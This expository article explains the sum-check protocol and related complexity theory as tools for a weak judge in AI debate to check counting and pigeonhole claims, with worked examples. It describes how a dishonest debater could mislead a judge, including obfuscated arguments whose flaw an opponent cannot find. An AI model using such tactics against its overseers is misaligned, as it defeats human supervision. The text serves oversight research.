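# Checking counting and pigeonhole claims in AI debate with the sum-check protocol

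## Counting claims, weak judges and proof by conversation

A counting claim is a claim about how many items have some property: exactly how many, roughly how many, or more than some other set contains. A pigeonhole claim is that two items must share a slot because there are more items than slots. Computer scientists have a precise theory of when someone with little time or computing power can check both kinds of claim. The theory matters for AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue in front of a weaker judge, because a debater can easily assert a total that the judge cannot recount. The theory's best-known tool for checking totals is the sum-check protocol, which lets a powerful but untrusted party prove a total through a short exchange of messages.

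### Three claims of rising difficulty

Let 1 mean true and 0 mean false. Of the eight strings of three bits x1, x2, x3, five satisfy the formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3): 010, 011, 101, 110 and 111. The string 001 fails the first bracket, 100 fails the second, and 000 fails both. The membership test decides whether a given string belongs to the set of satisfying strings. Here it checks only two brackets, so anyone can count the set by testing all eight strings. But a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible inputs, about 1.3 × 10^30, and testing them all at a billion a second would take roughly 40 trillion years.

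Suppose somebody claims that the larger formula has exactly N solutions. One solution proves that there is at least one, and the judge only has to run the membership test on it. Computer scientists call such an object a witness, meaning something concrete that a judge can inspect to confirm an existence claim. Ten different solutions prove "at least ten" in the same way. But no number of solutions can show that there are no more than N, since each new solution only raises the count. To prove "exactly five" for the toy set by listing, one has to show the five members and also show that 000, 001 and 100 fail. With 100 variables, the list of failures can be too long for any judge to read. The claim "fewer than N" is only an upper bound, so listing solutions can't support any part of it. Nobody has ruled out a cleverer short certificate, though most complexity theorists expect that none exists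 in general.

Comparing the sizes of two sets raises the same problem. Showing that more strings pass than fail requires a lower bound on the number that pass and an upper bound on the number that fail, and a single passing string is no evidence either way. Occasionally a formula's structure allows a shortcut. In the toy set, every failing string has x2 = 0, and changing that bit to 1 turns 000, 001 and 100 into 010, 011 and 110, which all pass. Each failing string therefore has a different passing partner, and 101 and 111 also pass, so most strings pass. This argument works without counting either set, but it depends on x2 occurring in both brackets, and large formulas usually lack such a convenient feature.

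The third claim is stranger because a correct proof of it can leave the judge without an example to check. If we sort the five toy strings by their first two bits, there are only four possible labels (00, 01, 10 and 11), so two of the strings must share one. That argument is complete, but it doesn't identify which two. Here a pair is easy to find, since 010 and 011 both have the label 01, and once someone points them out, the judge no longer needs the counting argument.

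Czyżewska, Drabik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subexponential Algorithms for Total Search Problems in the Dense Pigeonhole Regime* that finding the pair is not always so easy. One of their examples is a puzzle called Equal Sums, in which the task is to find two different subsets with the same sum, given m positive whole numbers whose total is less than 2^m − 1. The numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 have 16 subsets, counting the empty one, but the sums must lie between 0 and 14, which allows only 15 values. Two subsets must therefore have the same sum, and a little searching finds 2 + 5 = 3 + 4. The same argument works for 300 numbers, but the search becomes far longer. The fastest method that they cite for the general puzzle takes on the order of 2^(m/3) steps, which is 2^100 for 300 numbers. (Faster methods exist when the numbers are many and small.) Cryptography also relies on pairs that exist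 but are hard to find. A hash function maps long inputs to short outputs, so some inputs must collide, and its security depends on nobody being able to find a collision.

If no debater can produce the two strings that share a label, the argument depends on the counts, which must be at least five strings and at most four labels. It fails if there are only four strings. A pigeonhole claim without a witness is therefore a counting claim, and the judge must again check a total.

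### What a conversation can prove

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, models this situation with two parties. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim and defends it to an honest but weak verifier. The verifier is weak in the sense that it must finish in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. Theorists roughly equate polynomial time with efficiency.

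Completeness and soundness error measure how good a method of proof is. Completeness means that an honest prover of a true claim gets it accepted. The soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. For example, suppose the prover claims that two colas differ, but the verifier cannot taste any difference. The verifier pours one of the two at random, out of the prover's sight, and asks which it is. If the colas differ and the prover can taste it, the prover is right every time, so the test is complete. If they are identical, the prover can only guess, and the soundness error is 1/2. Twenty rounds with independent random choices reduce it to about one in a million. The verifier still cannot taste the difference, but is convinced because the prover correctly answered questions it could not predict, which is evidence that a written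 statement could not have provided.

Four classes of problem mark out what a weak verifier can hope for.

NP is the class of claims that have a short witness the verifier can check efficiently. The standard example is "This formula has at least one solution", with 010 as the witness for the toy formula. The prover sends one message, so no conversation is necessary.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many inputs pass an efficient test. "How many solutions does this formula have?" is one, and the toy answer is 5. Counting can be hard even where finding is easy. Given a table showing which of n workers can do which of n jobs, textbook methods quickly find a way to fill every job, if there is one. The number of ways to do it is the permanent of the table, a sum over all possible assignments, and the theorist Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing it is as hard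 as any problem in #P. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, sets out where matters stand. It is still open whether polynomial-time algorithms can solve the problems in #P. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that no polynomial-size procedure built only from additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Ordinary algorithms can do more than add and multiply, so the proof does not settle the question for them.

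Until recently, many theorists assumed that counting the solutions of a formula takes exponential time, and this common description of the difficulty is now out of date. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that takes less time, provided each bracket contains at most some fixed number of variables. For n variables, the main factor in its running time is 2^O(n log log n / √log n), which grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any positive c. This is still much faster growth than any polynomial, so the algorithm doesn't directly help a judge restricted to polynomial time.

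PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Checking an exact count is in PSPACE because a program can go through the inputs one at a time, add one to a counter whenever an input passes, and compare the total with N. For 100 variables, the program stores little more than the current string and the counter, about 200 bits in all, but it takes 40 trillion years to run.

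IP, short for interactive proof, is the class of claims that one untrusted prover can prove to an efficient, randomized verifier through conversation. The taste test is a small example. In a result published in 1992, the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that IP and PSPACE are the same class. Exact counts are in PSPACE, so a prover can use sum-check to prove "this formula has exactly N solutions" by conversation. The verifier doesn't have to do the long computation, but the prover still has to know the answer.

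### Debate before a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied this way of thinking to training AI systems. Developers often train a system by having people rate its behaviour, but the ratings become unreliable once the behaviour is too complicated for people to assess. The paper proposed training two systems against each other. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins and the other loses.

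Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears everything relevant about beaches, prices and the weather in February. Each reply narrows the dispute, until one debater has no answer that could change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch, on the theory that strong opponents will steer towards a branch where a lie is exposed. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

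An opponent helps with counting by attacking the half of the claim that has no witness. Suppose Alice lists 010, 011, 101 and 110 and claims that the toy set has no other members. Bob answers with 111, the judge runs the membership test once, and Alice loses. If she had listed all five members, Bob would have had no counterexample. In logical terms, a two-statement debate handles claims of the form "there is an x such that for every y", where Alice supplies x and Bob looks for a y that breaks the claim. This works only because the list is short, so a set with 2^60 members needs a longer debate.

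Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and proved that optimal play over a polynomial number of statements can settle any question in PSPACE. Their examples include exactly counting exponentially large collections. By Shamir's theorem, a single prover interacting with a randomized verifier can also settle any question in PSPACE, but the debate judge needs no randomness or algebra.

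The theorem assumes perfect play, and the paper's experiment was modest. Two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only six of them, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The result is encouraging for debate as a way of choosing evidence, but the experiment involved no counting and no human judge. In OpenAI's plain-language summary, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving granted that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements, and that people might be poor judges even of the small disputes at the end of a debate.

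Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the method needs two equally able systems, properly motivated to argue, one of which tells the truth. The 2018 theorem also allows the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the resulting problem to Beth Barnes's 2020 analysis of "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument whose flaw an equally strong opponent cannot efficiently find. This can easily happen in counting, where an honest debater may be quite sure that a total is wrong but unable to locate the error.

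### A formula to read, or a judgment to ask for

So far every set has been defined by a formula that both sides and the judge can read, so nobody can dispute whether 101 passes. Many counts that matter in practice involve sets with no such formula. Li and colleagues describe an AI agent doing quantitative social science, whose choice of statistical model is justified if most of the correct published papers in the field support it. No formula picks out those papers, so a person has to read each one and decide. Chen and colleagues describe a long legal contract, where a competent reader's judgment determines whether each passage is correct. The claim that the contract has no faulty passages is a counting claim with N equal to zero.

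Theorists model such judgments as an oracle, a function with hidden workings that anyone can query. It takes a paper or a passage and returns yes or no. Each query may take an hour of an expert's time, so a good protocol makes few queries.

The toy set shows how much the judge loses without the formula. With the formula, the judge can reason about many strings at once. If x2 is 1, both brackets hold whatever the other bits are, which gives four solutions. If x2 is 0, then x1 and x3 must both be 1, which gives one more. The judge gets the total of five without running the membership test. If the same set is hidden behind an oracle, the judge can only ask about one string at a time. After seven answers the total is still uncertain by one, because the first seven answers don't determine the eighth. For a very large set, a random sample of queries would give a decent estimate of the proportion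 that pass, but not an exact total.

Chen and colleagues point out that classical interactive proofs assume a computation that someone has written out mathematically. Sum-check does too, because it works on the text of the formula, which an oracle does not have. A debate can require less, since its judge may need only a single answer about a single item at the end.

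## A formula has exactly N solutions: the sum-check protocol step by step

The sum-check protocol turns a claim about a total over 2^n strings into a claim about the value of one polynomial at one point, which the verifier can compute alone. It takes n rounds, one for each variable. In each round the prover sends a short polynomial, and the verifier does a little arithmetic and picks a random number. The protocol needs only one prover, so the judge of a debate could run it with just the debater who asserts the total.

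### Turning the formula into a polynomial

A formula has a value only when every variable is 0 or 1. The verifier will need to ask about other inputs, such as x1 = 10, so both parties first replace the formula with a polynomial that equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false. Computer scientists call this arithmetization. It takes three rules:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x
- "x and y" becomes xy
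- "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

The third rule follows from the other two, because "x or y" means that x and y are not both false. The simpler x + y would give 2 when both are true. *The sum-check protocol* (Wu) uses the same pattern for a bracket with three terms, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

The toy formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) becomes

g(x1, x2, x3) = [1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2)] · [1 − (1 − x2)(1 − x3)].

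On 101 both brackets equal 1, so g is 1, and on 001 the first bracket equals 0, so g is 0. Adding g over all eight strings therefore gives 5, the number of solutions. g can also be evaluated at other points, such as (10, 3, 7), where the brackets are −17 and −11 and their product is 187.

The degree of g in a variable is the highest power of that variable in g. The protocol depends on these degrees being small. Here the degree is 1 for x1 and x3, and 2 for x2, which occurs in both brackets. A variable's degree is never more than the number of times it occurs in the formula, so the verifier can bound it by counting occurrences.

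Other polynomials also agree with the formula on the eight strings, and one of them gives the count from a single evaluation. Replacing x2² with x2 makes no difference when x2 is 0 or 1, and it reduces g to x2 + x1x3 − x1x2x3. At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) this equals 5/8, the proportion of strings that pass. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*: if no variable has a power above 1, the polynomial's value with every variable set to 1/2, times 2^n, is the count. But nobody knows how to evaluate the reduced polynomial efficiently for large formulas in general. The original g is easy to evaluate anywhere, but at the same point it equals 9/16, which is not the proportion that pass. The verifier therefore keeps g and relies on the prover for the total.

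### The rounds

Both parties do all arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The remainders 0 to p − 1 form a field, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero.

The prover first states the total. Each round then has three steps:

1. The prover sends a polynomial s(X) in a single variable. An honest prover computes it by putting the random numbers from earlier rounds in place of the earlier variables, leaving the current variable as X, and summing g over all 0/1 values of the later variables.
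2. The verifier checks that the degree of s is within the limit and that s(0) + s(1) equals the current claim. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random field point r and sends it to the prover. The value s(r) becomes the new current claim.

After the last round, no variables are left to sum over, and the claim is that g(r1, …, rn) equals a particular number. The verifier evaluates g at that point and accepts if the two numbers match.

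Step 2 works because every string has either 0 or 1 in the current position, so the total is the sum over the strings with 0 there plus the sum over the strings with 1. The verifier now has two claims, one about s(0) and one about s(1). If it pursued both, the number of claims would double in every round, so Step 3 replaces them with one. The paper that introduced the method, *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), presents this as a new technique, in which the verifier reduces questions about a low-degree polynomial at two points to a question about one new point.

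The verifier cannot skip the last evaluation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies the protocol to proofs about how a language model was trained, states, "Sumcheck reduces the size of a claim; it never discharges one." Here the verifier can do the evaluation because it has the formula, whereas a human judgment about papers or contracts is not defined at a point like (10, 3, 7).

### An honest proof that the answer is 5

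Take p = 97 and let the prover claim that the total is 5.

In the first round, the prover keeps x1 as a variable X and sums over x2 and x3. If x2 = 1, both brackets equal 1, so the two possible values of x3 contribute 2. If x2 = 0, the brackets reduce to X and x3, and their product is 0 when x3 = 0 and X when x3 = 1. An honest prover therefore sends the polynomial 2 + X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which add up to the claimed 5, so the check succeeds. The verifier picks r1 = 10, and the new claim is that g(10, x2, x3) sums to 12 over the four settings of x2 and x3.

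In the second round, the first bracket is 10 − 9Y, and the second is Y when x3 = 0 and 1 when x3 = 1, for a sum of 1 + Y. The prover multiplies 10 − 9Y by 1 + Y and sends 10 + Y − 9Y². Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 2, which add up to 12. The verifier picks r2 = 3, where the polynomial equals 10 + 3 − 81 = −68, or 29 modulo 97.

Only x3 is left in the third round. With x1 = 10 and x2 = 3, the brackets are −17 and 3 − 2Z, and the prover sends their product, −51 + 34Z. Its values at 0 and 1 are −51 and −17, which add up to −68. The verifier picks r3 = 7, which gives −51 + 238 = 187, or 90 modulo 97.

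Now the verifier evaluates g at 10, 3 and 7 itself. As above, it gets 187, which is 90 modulo 97, and accepts. An honest prover passes every check whatever the random numbers are, so completeness holds with certainty. The verifier has not tested any of the eight strings, and the intermediate numbers 12, 29 and 90 are not counts of anything.

### A prover who claims 6

Suppose instead that the prover claims 6. It cannot send the honest polynomial 2 + X, because the values at 0 and 1 add to 5. It could send 2 + 2X, with values 2 and 4, and pass the first check. But 2 + 2X and 2 + X agree only at X = 0. If the verifier picks r1 = 0, the new claim is that two solutions begin with 0. That is true, so the prover can answer honestly from then on and the verifier will accept 6. At each of the other 96 points, the new claim is false and the prover has to keep lying.

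With the same random numbers as before, the rest of the conversation might go as follows.

| Round | Honest polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Random point | True value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + X | 2 + 2X | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 10 + Y − 9Y² | 10 + 10Y − 8Y² | 3 | 29 | 65 |
| 3 | −51 + 34Z | −51 + 70Z | 7 | 90 | 51 |

Every polynomial in the third column passes its check. For instance, 10 + 10Y − 8Y² has the values 10 and 12 at 0 and 1, which add up to the false claim of 22. It agrees with the honest polynomial at two points, 0 and 88, which is the most that two different polynomials of degree 2 can share. The verifier picked neither point. In the last round, the prover would have escaped detection only if the verifier had picked Z = 0. The prover's final claim is that g(10, 3, 7) is 51, but the verifier computes 90 and rejects. Even a prover who lies as well as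 possible in every round succeeds with probability 1 − (96 × 95 × 96)/97³, or about 4.07%.

The verifier must pick its random numbers from the whole field. If it picked only 0 or 1, the prover could put the whole error into one half of the strings, and the verifier would check the other half with probability 1/2. Over 100 rounds, the verifier would catch a liar only if it picked the half with the error every time, which has probability 2^−100. Low-degree polynomials solve this problem because a polynomial with a false value at 0 or 1 is also wrong at nearly every other point.

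### Why the bound holds

The proof needs the fact from school algebra that two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. For every point r where the difference is zero, we can divide out a factor X − r, which lowers the degree by 1, so there can be at most d such points. We work modulo a prime because this argument requires that a product be zero only if one of its factors is zero. That rule fails modulo 8, where the polynomial X² − 1 has degree 2 but is zero at 1, 3, 5 and 7.

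Suppose the claim at the start of a round is false. The honest polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the true total, so it would fail the check. To pass, the prover must send a different polynomial. If the degree limit for that round is d, the two polynomials agree at no more than d of the p field points. The next claim is therefore also false unless the random point is one of these, which happens with probability at most d/p.

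If the claim is still false after the last round, the verifier discovers this by evaluating g. A false total can therefore get through only if a false claim turns into a true one in some round. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for the separate rounds:

soundness error ≤ (d1 + d2 + … + dn)/p.

For the toy formula, this bound is (1 + 2 + 1)/97 = 4/97, or about 4.12%. The best possible liar succeeds with probability 4.07%.

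Sum-check makes no assumption about the prover's computing power, and the verifier has no secrets. In the cola test the verifier had to pour out of the prover's sight, but in sum-check it announces every random number. It must wait to announce each one until the prover has sent that round's polynomial. A prover who knew in advance that r1 would be 10 could send 74 + 52X. Modulo 97, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and its value at 10 is 12, which matches the true polynomial. The verifier would then be certain to accept 6.

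The degree check is just as important. Without it, the prover could claim 6 and send 3 + X − X^96. Modulo 97, X^96 equals 1 for every X except 0, so this polynomial agrees with 2 + X at 96 of the 97 points. At 0 it is 3 instead of 2, so its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed 6.

*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of soundness. Its theorem uses the simple bound nd/p, where d is the total degree of the polynomial, and it notes that using the degree in each variable gives a tighter bound. The difference is noticeable when the prime is small. The toy polynomial has total degree 4, so the simple bound is 12/97, three times the tighter bound of 4/97.

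### How large the prime must be

The verifier checks the total only modulo p, so it cannot tell apart two claims that differ by a multiple of p. With p = 5, a correct proof that the toy formula has five solutions would also pass as a proof that it has none. With p = 7, the verifier could confuse 0 with 7 and 1 with 8. The toy count lies between 0 and 8, so p must be at least 11, the first prime above 8. The verifier must also reject any claim outside that range. Otherwise, with p = 97, a claim of 102 solutions would pass, because 102 and 5 are the same modulo 97.

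A formula with n variables can have up to 2^n solutions, so p must be larger than 2^n. *Arithmetization in probabilistic proof systems* (Oded Goldreich, 2024) uses a field with between 2^n and 2^(n+1) elements. In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the prover chooses p and supplies a short proof that it is prime, so the verifier doesn't have to find a prime.

If a formula has 100 variables and 300 brackets, each containing three different variables (possibly negated), the variables occur 900 times altogether, so the degrees add up to at most 900. With p close to 2^128, the chance that a false total gets through (the soundness error) is at most 900/2^128, or roughly 2.6 × 10^−36. This is about the chance of guessing 118 coin tosses in a row. Even a prime barely above 2^100 would give a bound of about 7 × 10^−28.

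The verifier does very little work. The 100 polynomials have at most 1,000 coefficients in total, which take up 16 kilobytes at 128 bits per coefficient. Evaluating each polynomial at its random point, and then g at the end, takes fewer than 2,000 multiplications.

These figures apply to the formula the verifier uses, which may not express the intended question. If a translator left out the second bracket of the toy formula, an honest prover would correctly show that the rest has six solutions, and the verifier would always accept. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) treats this possible mismatch as a separate part of the security argument for a descendant of sum-check that checks database updates. Much of the paper proves that the algebraic conditions accept only valid updates. A judge who lets a debater write the formula needs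 similar assurance that it expresses the intended question.

### From one formula to all of #P

The protocol covers every problem in #P because any efficient test can be written as a formula. The formula has a variable for each intermediate value in the test's computation, and clauses requiring each value to follow correctly from earlier ones. The input determines all the intermediate values, so each passing input corresponds to exactly one solution and each failing input to none. The formula therefore has exactly as many solutions as there are passing inputs, and it is only polynomially longer than the description of the test.

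#P contains counting problems and IP contains claims, so theorists use "#P ⊆ IP" as shorthand to mean that a prover can prove "the count is exactly N" for any problem in #P. This includes N = 0, the claim that a formula has no solutions. Claims of this kind make up the class coNP.

The protocol also works for claims that depend on several counts, since the verifier can run it once for each count. Boston University's lecture notes combine this with Seinosuke Toda's theorem, which implies that enough exact counts can settle any claim with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", such as "there is an x such that for every y there is a z". Theorists call the class of all such claims the polynomial hierarchy.

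The protocol uses one round per variable, and there is good evidence that the number of rounds must grow with the number of variables to some extent. Lund and colleagues point out that if a fixed number of rounds were enough, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which most theorists think is very unlikely. Goldreich notes that treating each group of variables as a single variable with s possible values instead of two divides the number of rounds by log2 s but multiplies the total communication by about s/log s.

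### Why it was a surprise in 1989

Most researchers had expected interactive proofs to be only slightly more powerful than NP, according to O'Donnell's *A history of the PCP Theorem*. This was reasonable given the best example of their power, a proof that two networks are different even after relabelling their points. Much as in the cola test, the verifier scrambles one of the networks and asks the prover which one it was. Nothing about this proof suggested that a prover could establish the exact number of solutions of a formula.

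A 1988 theorem also seemed to be an obstacle. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some claims in coNP have no interactive proof, even though the prover and the verifier can both query it. A result relativizes if it remains true when every party is given access to the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. The standard methods of complexity theory produced results that relativize, so they could not show that coNP is in IP. László Babai, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, describes the effect on researchers as an "emotional barrier" in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*.

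On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan e-mailed colleagues a proof that several provers who cannot communicate can prove the value of a permanent. Fortnow, Howard Karloff and the student Carsten Lund then looked for a way to do it with one prover. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Breaking Walls* (2009) that Lund came into the office to ask why a protocol for the permanent didn't work, and they discovered that it did. They sent out the result on 13 December with Nisan as a co-author. On 26 December, Adi Shamir announced the extension to all of PSPACE. This extension raised a new difficulty, because every "for all" in a formula can double the degree of the polynomial. Shamir kept the degrees low by introducing extra variables.

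The original protocol checked permanents rather than the number of solutions to a formula. To check the permanent of a table with N rows and N columns, the verifier asks for the permanents of N smaller tables and checks that they combine to give the claimed value. If they do but the claim is false, at least one of the answers is false. The verifier then merges the tables two at a time. For tables C and D, the prover sends the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. The verifier checks its values at x = 0 and x = 1 and continues with the table at a random x. Eventually a single table with one entry remains, and its permanent is that entry. The soundness error is below N³/p. Lund and colleagues credit the version that counts a formula's solutions directly to Babai and Fortnow, and to Shamir.

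The 1988 theorem is still correct, but it doesn't rule out sum-check. The sum-check verifier uses the formula itself to evaluate g at points such as (10, 3, 7), and an oracle that answers only about strings of 0s and 1s can't supply such values. Lund and colleagues believed theirs was the first result to contradict what a published oracle construction had suggested.

### What the honest prover has to compute

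The verifier does little work because the prover does so much. To find the first polynomial in the 100-variable example directly, the prover has to sum g over 2^99 settings of the other variables, and repeat this at enough points to determine the polynomial, typically about ten if the variable occurs nine times. That is around five times as much work as testing every string once. Later rounds take less work, because each random number fixes another variable and halves the number of settings. The total is still on the order of 2^n steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the polynomials' degrees.

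Georgetown University's lecture slides conclude that the protocol is not practical for this reason. They describe the 2^n steps as seemingly unavoidable, since no faster way of counting solutions was known. OpenAI's 2026 counting algorithm is faster for formulas with short brackets, but it doesn't immediately give a faster prover. After the first round, the prover needs weighted sums, in which a string can count as 10 or −9, for example, instead of 1. Rewriting these sums as ordinary counts adds variables, which could use up the time saved.

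In principle the prover needs no ability beyond counting, because it can work out all its messages from the answers to polynomially many #P questions. In the permanent protocol, it only has to compute more permanents. Lund and colleagues concluded that anyone with a program that supposedly computes permanents can check a particular answer by running the verifier and using the same program as the prover. If the answer is wrong, the program will almost certainly fail one of the checks. An untrusted AI system can serve as the prover in the same way, provided it can do the computation.

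A prover using sum-check has to compute exact totals even for claims that don't seem to require counting, such as "this formula has no solutions." In 1992 Lund and colleagues asked whether such claims have an interactive proof in which the honest prover only has to decide whether formulas have solutions. The Georgetown material lists essentially the same question as open.

More recent work reduces the prover's work for formulas with helpful structure. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) builds a prover around binary decision diagrams, which represent a formula as a flowchart and merge identical parts. These diagrams are compact for some formulas but exponentially large for others. A program that already counts solutions this way can also produce the proof, with an overhead proportional to the size of the diagrams it builds. In the paper's experiments,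 the verifier's running time was negligible and the probability of error was at most 10^−10.

Czerner and colleagues check only claims that a formula has no solutions, starting from the proof that an ordinary solver produces. Their verifier questions two provers that cannot communicate. In tests with up to 250 variables and 1,688 brackets, the verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional proof checker, while the provers took about 150 times as long as the solver. The solver's proof can be exponentially long, so the method helps only when the solver can finish.

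Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum instead limited the kind of computation to be checked. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* describes the resulting protocols, in which the honest prover also runs in polynomial time. These protocols work for a count over a million database records, which a prover can easily go through even if the judge can't, but not for a count over 2^100 strings.

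## One set is larger than another, so two items must share a slot

A judge who can check an exact total can also check which of two sets is larger, and therefore whether two items must share a slot. Both checks need only the sum-check protocol, provided that formulas define the sets and a circuit assigns items to slots.

### Comparing two exact counts

The simplest way to prove that A is larger than B is to run sum-check twice. The prover states both totals and proves each one, and the verifier checks that A's total is larger. If A isn't larger but the comparison passes, at least one of the stated totals is false. The verifier accepts only if both runs succeed, so the soundness error is at most the larger of the two runs' errors.

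The prover can also compare the two sizes in one run. Let gA and gB be the polynomials for two formulas with the same n variables. The sum of gA − gB over all 0/1 inputs is the size of A minus the size of B, and the prover claims that it equals some positive number D. For example, five strings pass the toy formula and three fail it, so D is 2. The polynomial for the failing strings is 1 − g, so the difference polynomial is g − (1 − g), or 2g − 1. In the first round an honest prover sends 2X, because the strings that begin with 0 split evenly, while three of those that begin with 1 pass and one fails. If one formula has fewer variables, the parties multiply its polynomial by 1 − x for each missing variable x, so that each member counts only once.

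Checking a difference requires a larger prime than checking a single count, because a difference can be negative. For three variables, 11 is large enough for a single count, but the verifier sees only remainders modulo p, and −5 and 6 have the same remainder modulo 11. If A had one member and B had six, a prover could therefore claim that A was larger by 6 and pass every check while sending only correct polynomials. The true difference lies between −2^n and 2^n, and the verifier rejects any claimed difference D outside the range from 1 to 2^n. When A isn't larger, D and the true difference are therefore at most 2^(n+1) apart, so they have different remainders modulo any prime above 2^(n+1). For three variables, 17 is enough.

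The sum-check protocol takes the same number of rounds whether one set is larger by a single string out of 2^100 or by a wide margin. A random sample would almost certainly miss a difference of one string.

### A certificate in three parts

Now let f be a circuit that assigns a slot to every item in A, and let B be the set of slots. The prover establishes three things:

1. A has exactly a members.
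2. B has exactly b members, and b is less than a.
3. The number of members of A that f sends outside B is zero.

Together these imply that two members of A share a slot. People easily forget the third part because it is obvious in most textbook examples. Suppose we remove 101 from the toy set and let f(x) = (x1, x3), which keeps the first and last bits. The four remaining strings go to 00, 01, 10 and 11, so no two share a slot. But a debater who lists only 01, 10 and 11 as slots can truthfully report four items and three slots. The third count reveals the omission because it is 1, since f sends 010 to the unlisted slot 00.

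If there is no collision, at least one of the three claims is false, so the soundness error is at most the largest error of the three runs. In a debate, an opponent who can find a member of A that f sends outside B can attack the third claim with less work by naming it.

For the third count, the parties need a formula that is true when x is in A and f(x) is not in B. A circuit can use the output of one gate in many places, and writing it out as an ordinary formula means copying that gate each time. The copies can double with every layer. The parties avoid this by giving each gate its own variable, as in the translation of an efficient test into a formula. Hirsch (2026), in *Cutting Planes and other proof systems*, translates an "and" gate with inputs u and v and output w into three brackets:

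- (not w or u)
- (not w or v)
- (w or not u or not v)

Whatever u and v are, exactly one value of w satisfies all three brackets, so the gate variables leave the count unchanged.

This argument needs all three brackets. Without the last one, w could be 0 even when u and v are both 1, and a single gate would have five valid assignments instead of four. Leaving out a bracket like this one often doesn't affect whether a formula has a solution, but it changes the number of solutions in a counting claim.

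A circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates gives a formula with at least 1,100 variables, but the honest prover can sum over at most about 2^100 cases per round instead of 2^1100 assignments. It can do this if the protocol starts with the last gate, goes back to the first and then goes through the inputs, because the inputs then always determine the gates still to be summed. The degrees can also stay low. *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir* (Choudhuri, Hubáček and colleagues, 2019) uses a known rewriting that preserves the count and leaves each variable in at most four brackets. For a formula of that kind with 1,100 variables, the soundness error is at most 4,400/p, or about 1.3 × 10^−35 with p close to 2^128.

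In the original toy set, with 101 restored, the first count is 5. The slots are all four two-bit strings, so the second count is 4, and f maps every string in the set to one of these slots. Two of the five strings must therefore agree in their first and last bits. The only such pair is 101 and 111, and nobody has to show either string to the judge.

### Counting colliding pairs

A prover can also count the collisions. The formula has two copies of the variables, x and x′, and is true when both strings are in A and f(x) = f(x′). In the toy case it has seven solutions. Five pair a string with itself, and the other two are 101 with 111 and 111 with 101. Subtracting the size of A leaves 2, which is one colliding pair counted in both orders.

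This method doesn't need the set B, and it also works when there are more slots than items, where a collision is possible but not guaranteed. But the sum is over pairs of strings, and with 100 variables there are 2^200 pairs, about 1.6 × 10^60. The prime has to be larger than that, and a prover who goes through the pairs one by one does far more work than one who counts A.

### Why it is harder to count occupied slots

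The most direct test for a collision would be to count the slots that contain at least one item. These slots form the image of A under f, written f(A). If the image is smaller than A, two items have collided, and otherwise none have.

The ordinary protocol doesn't directly apply to f(A) because it needs an efficient membership test. The judge can decide whether a string is in A by evaluating a formula, but deciding whether a slot y is in f(A) means finding out whether some x in A satisfies f(x) = y, which may require a search through 2^n strings.

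Adding x as an extra variable doesn't help. Gate variables preserve a count because each one has only one possible value, but x can have several values for the same slot. In the toy case, "x is in A and f(x) = y" has five solutions, although the image has only four members, because 101 and 111 both map to slot 11 and the count includes that slot twice.

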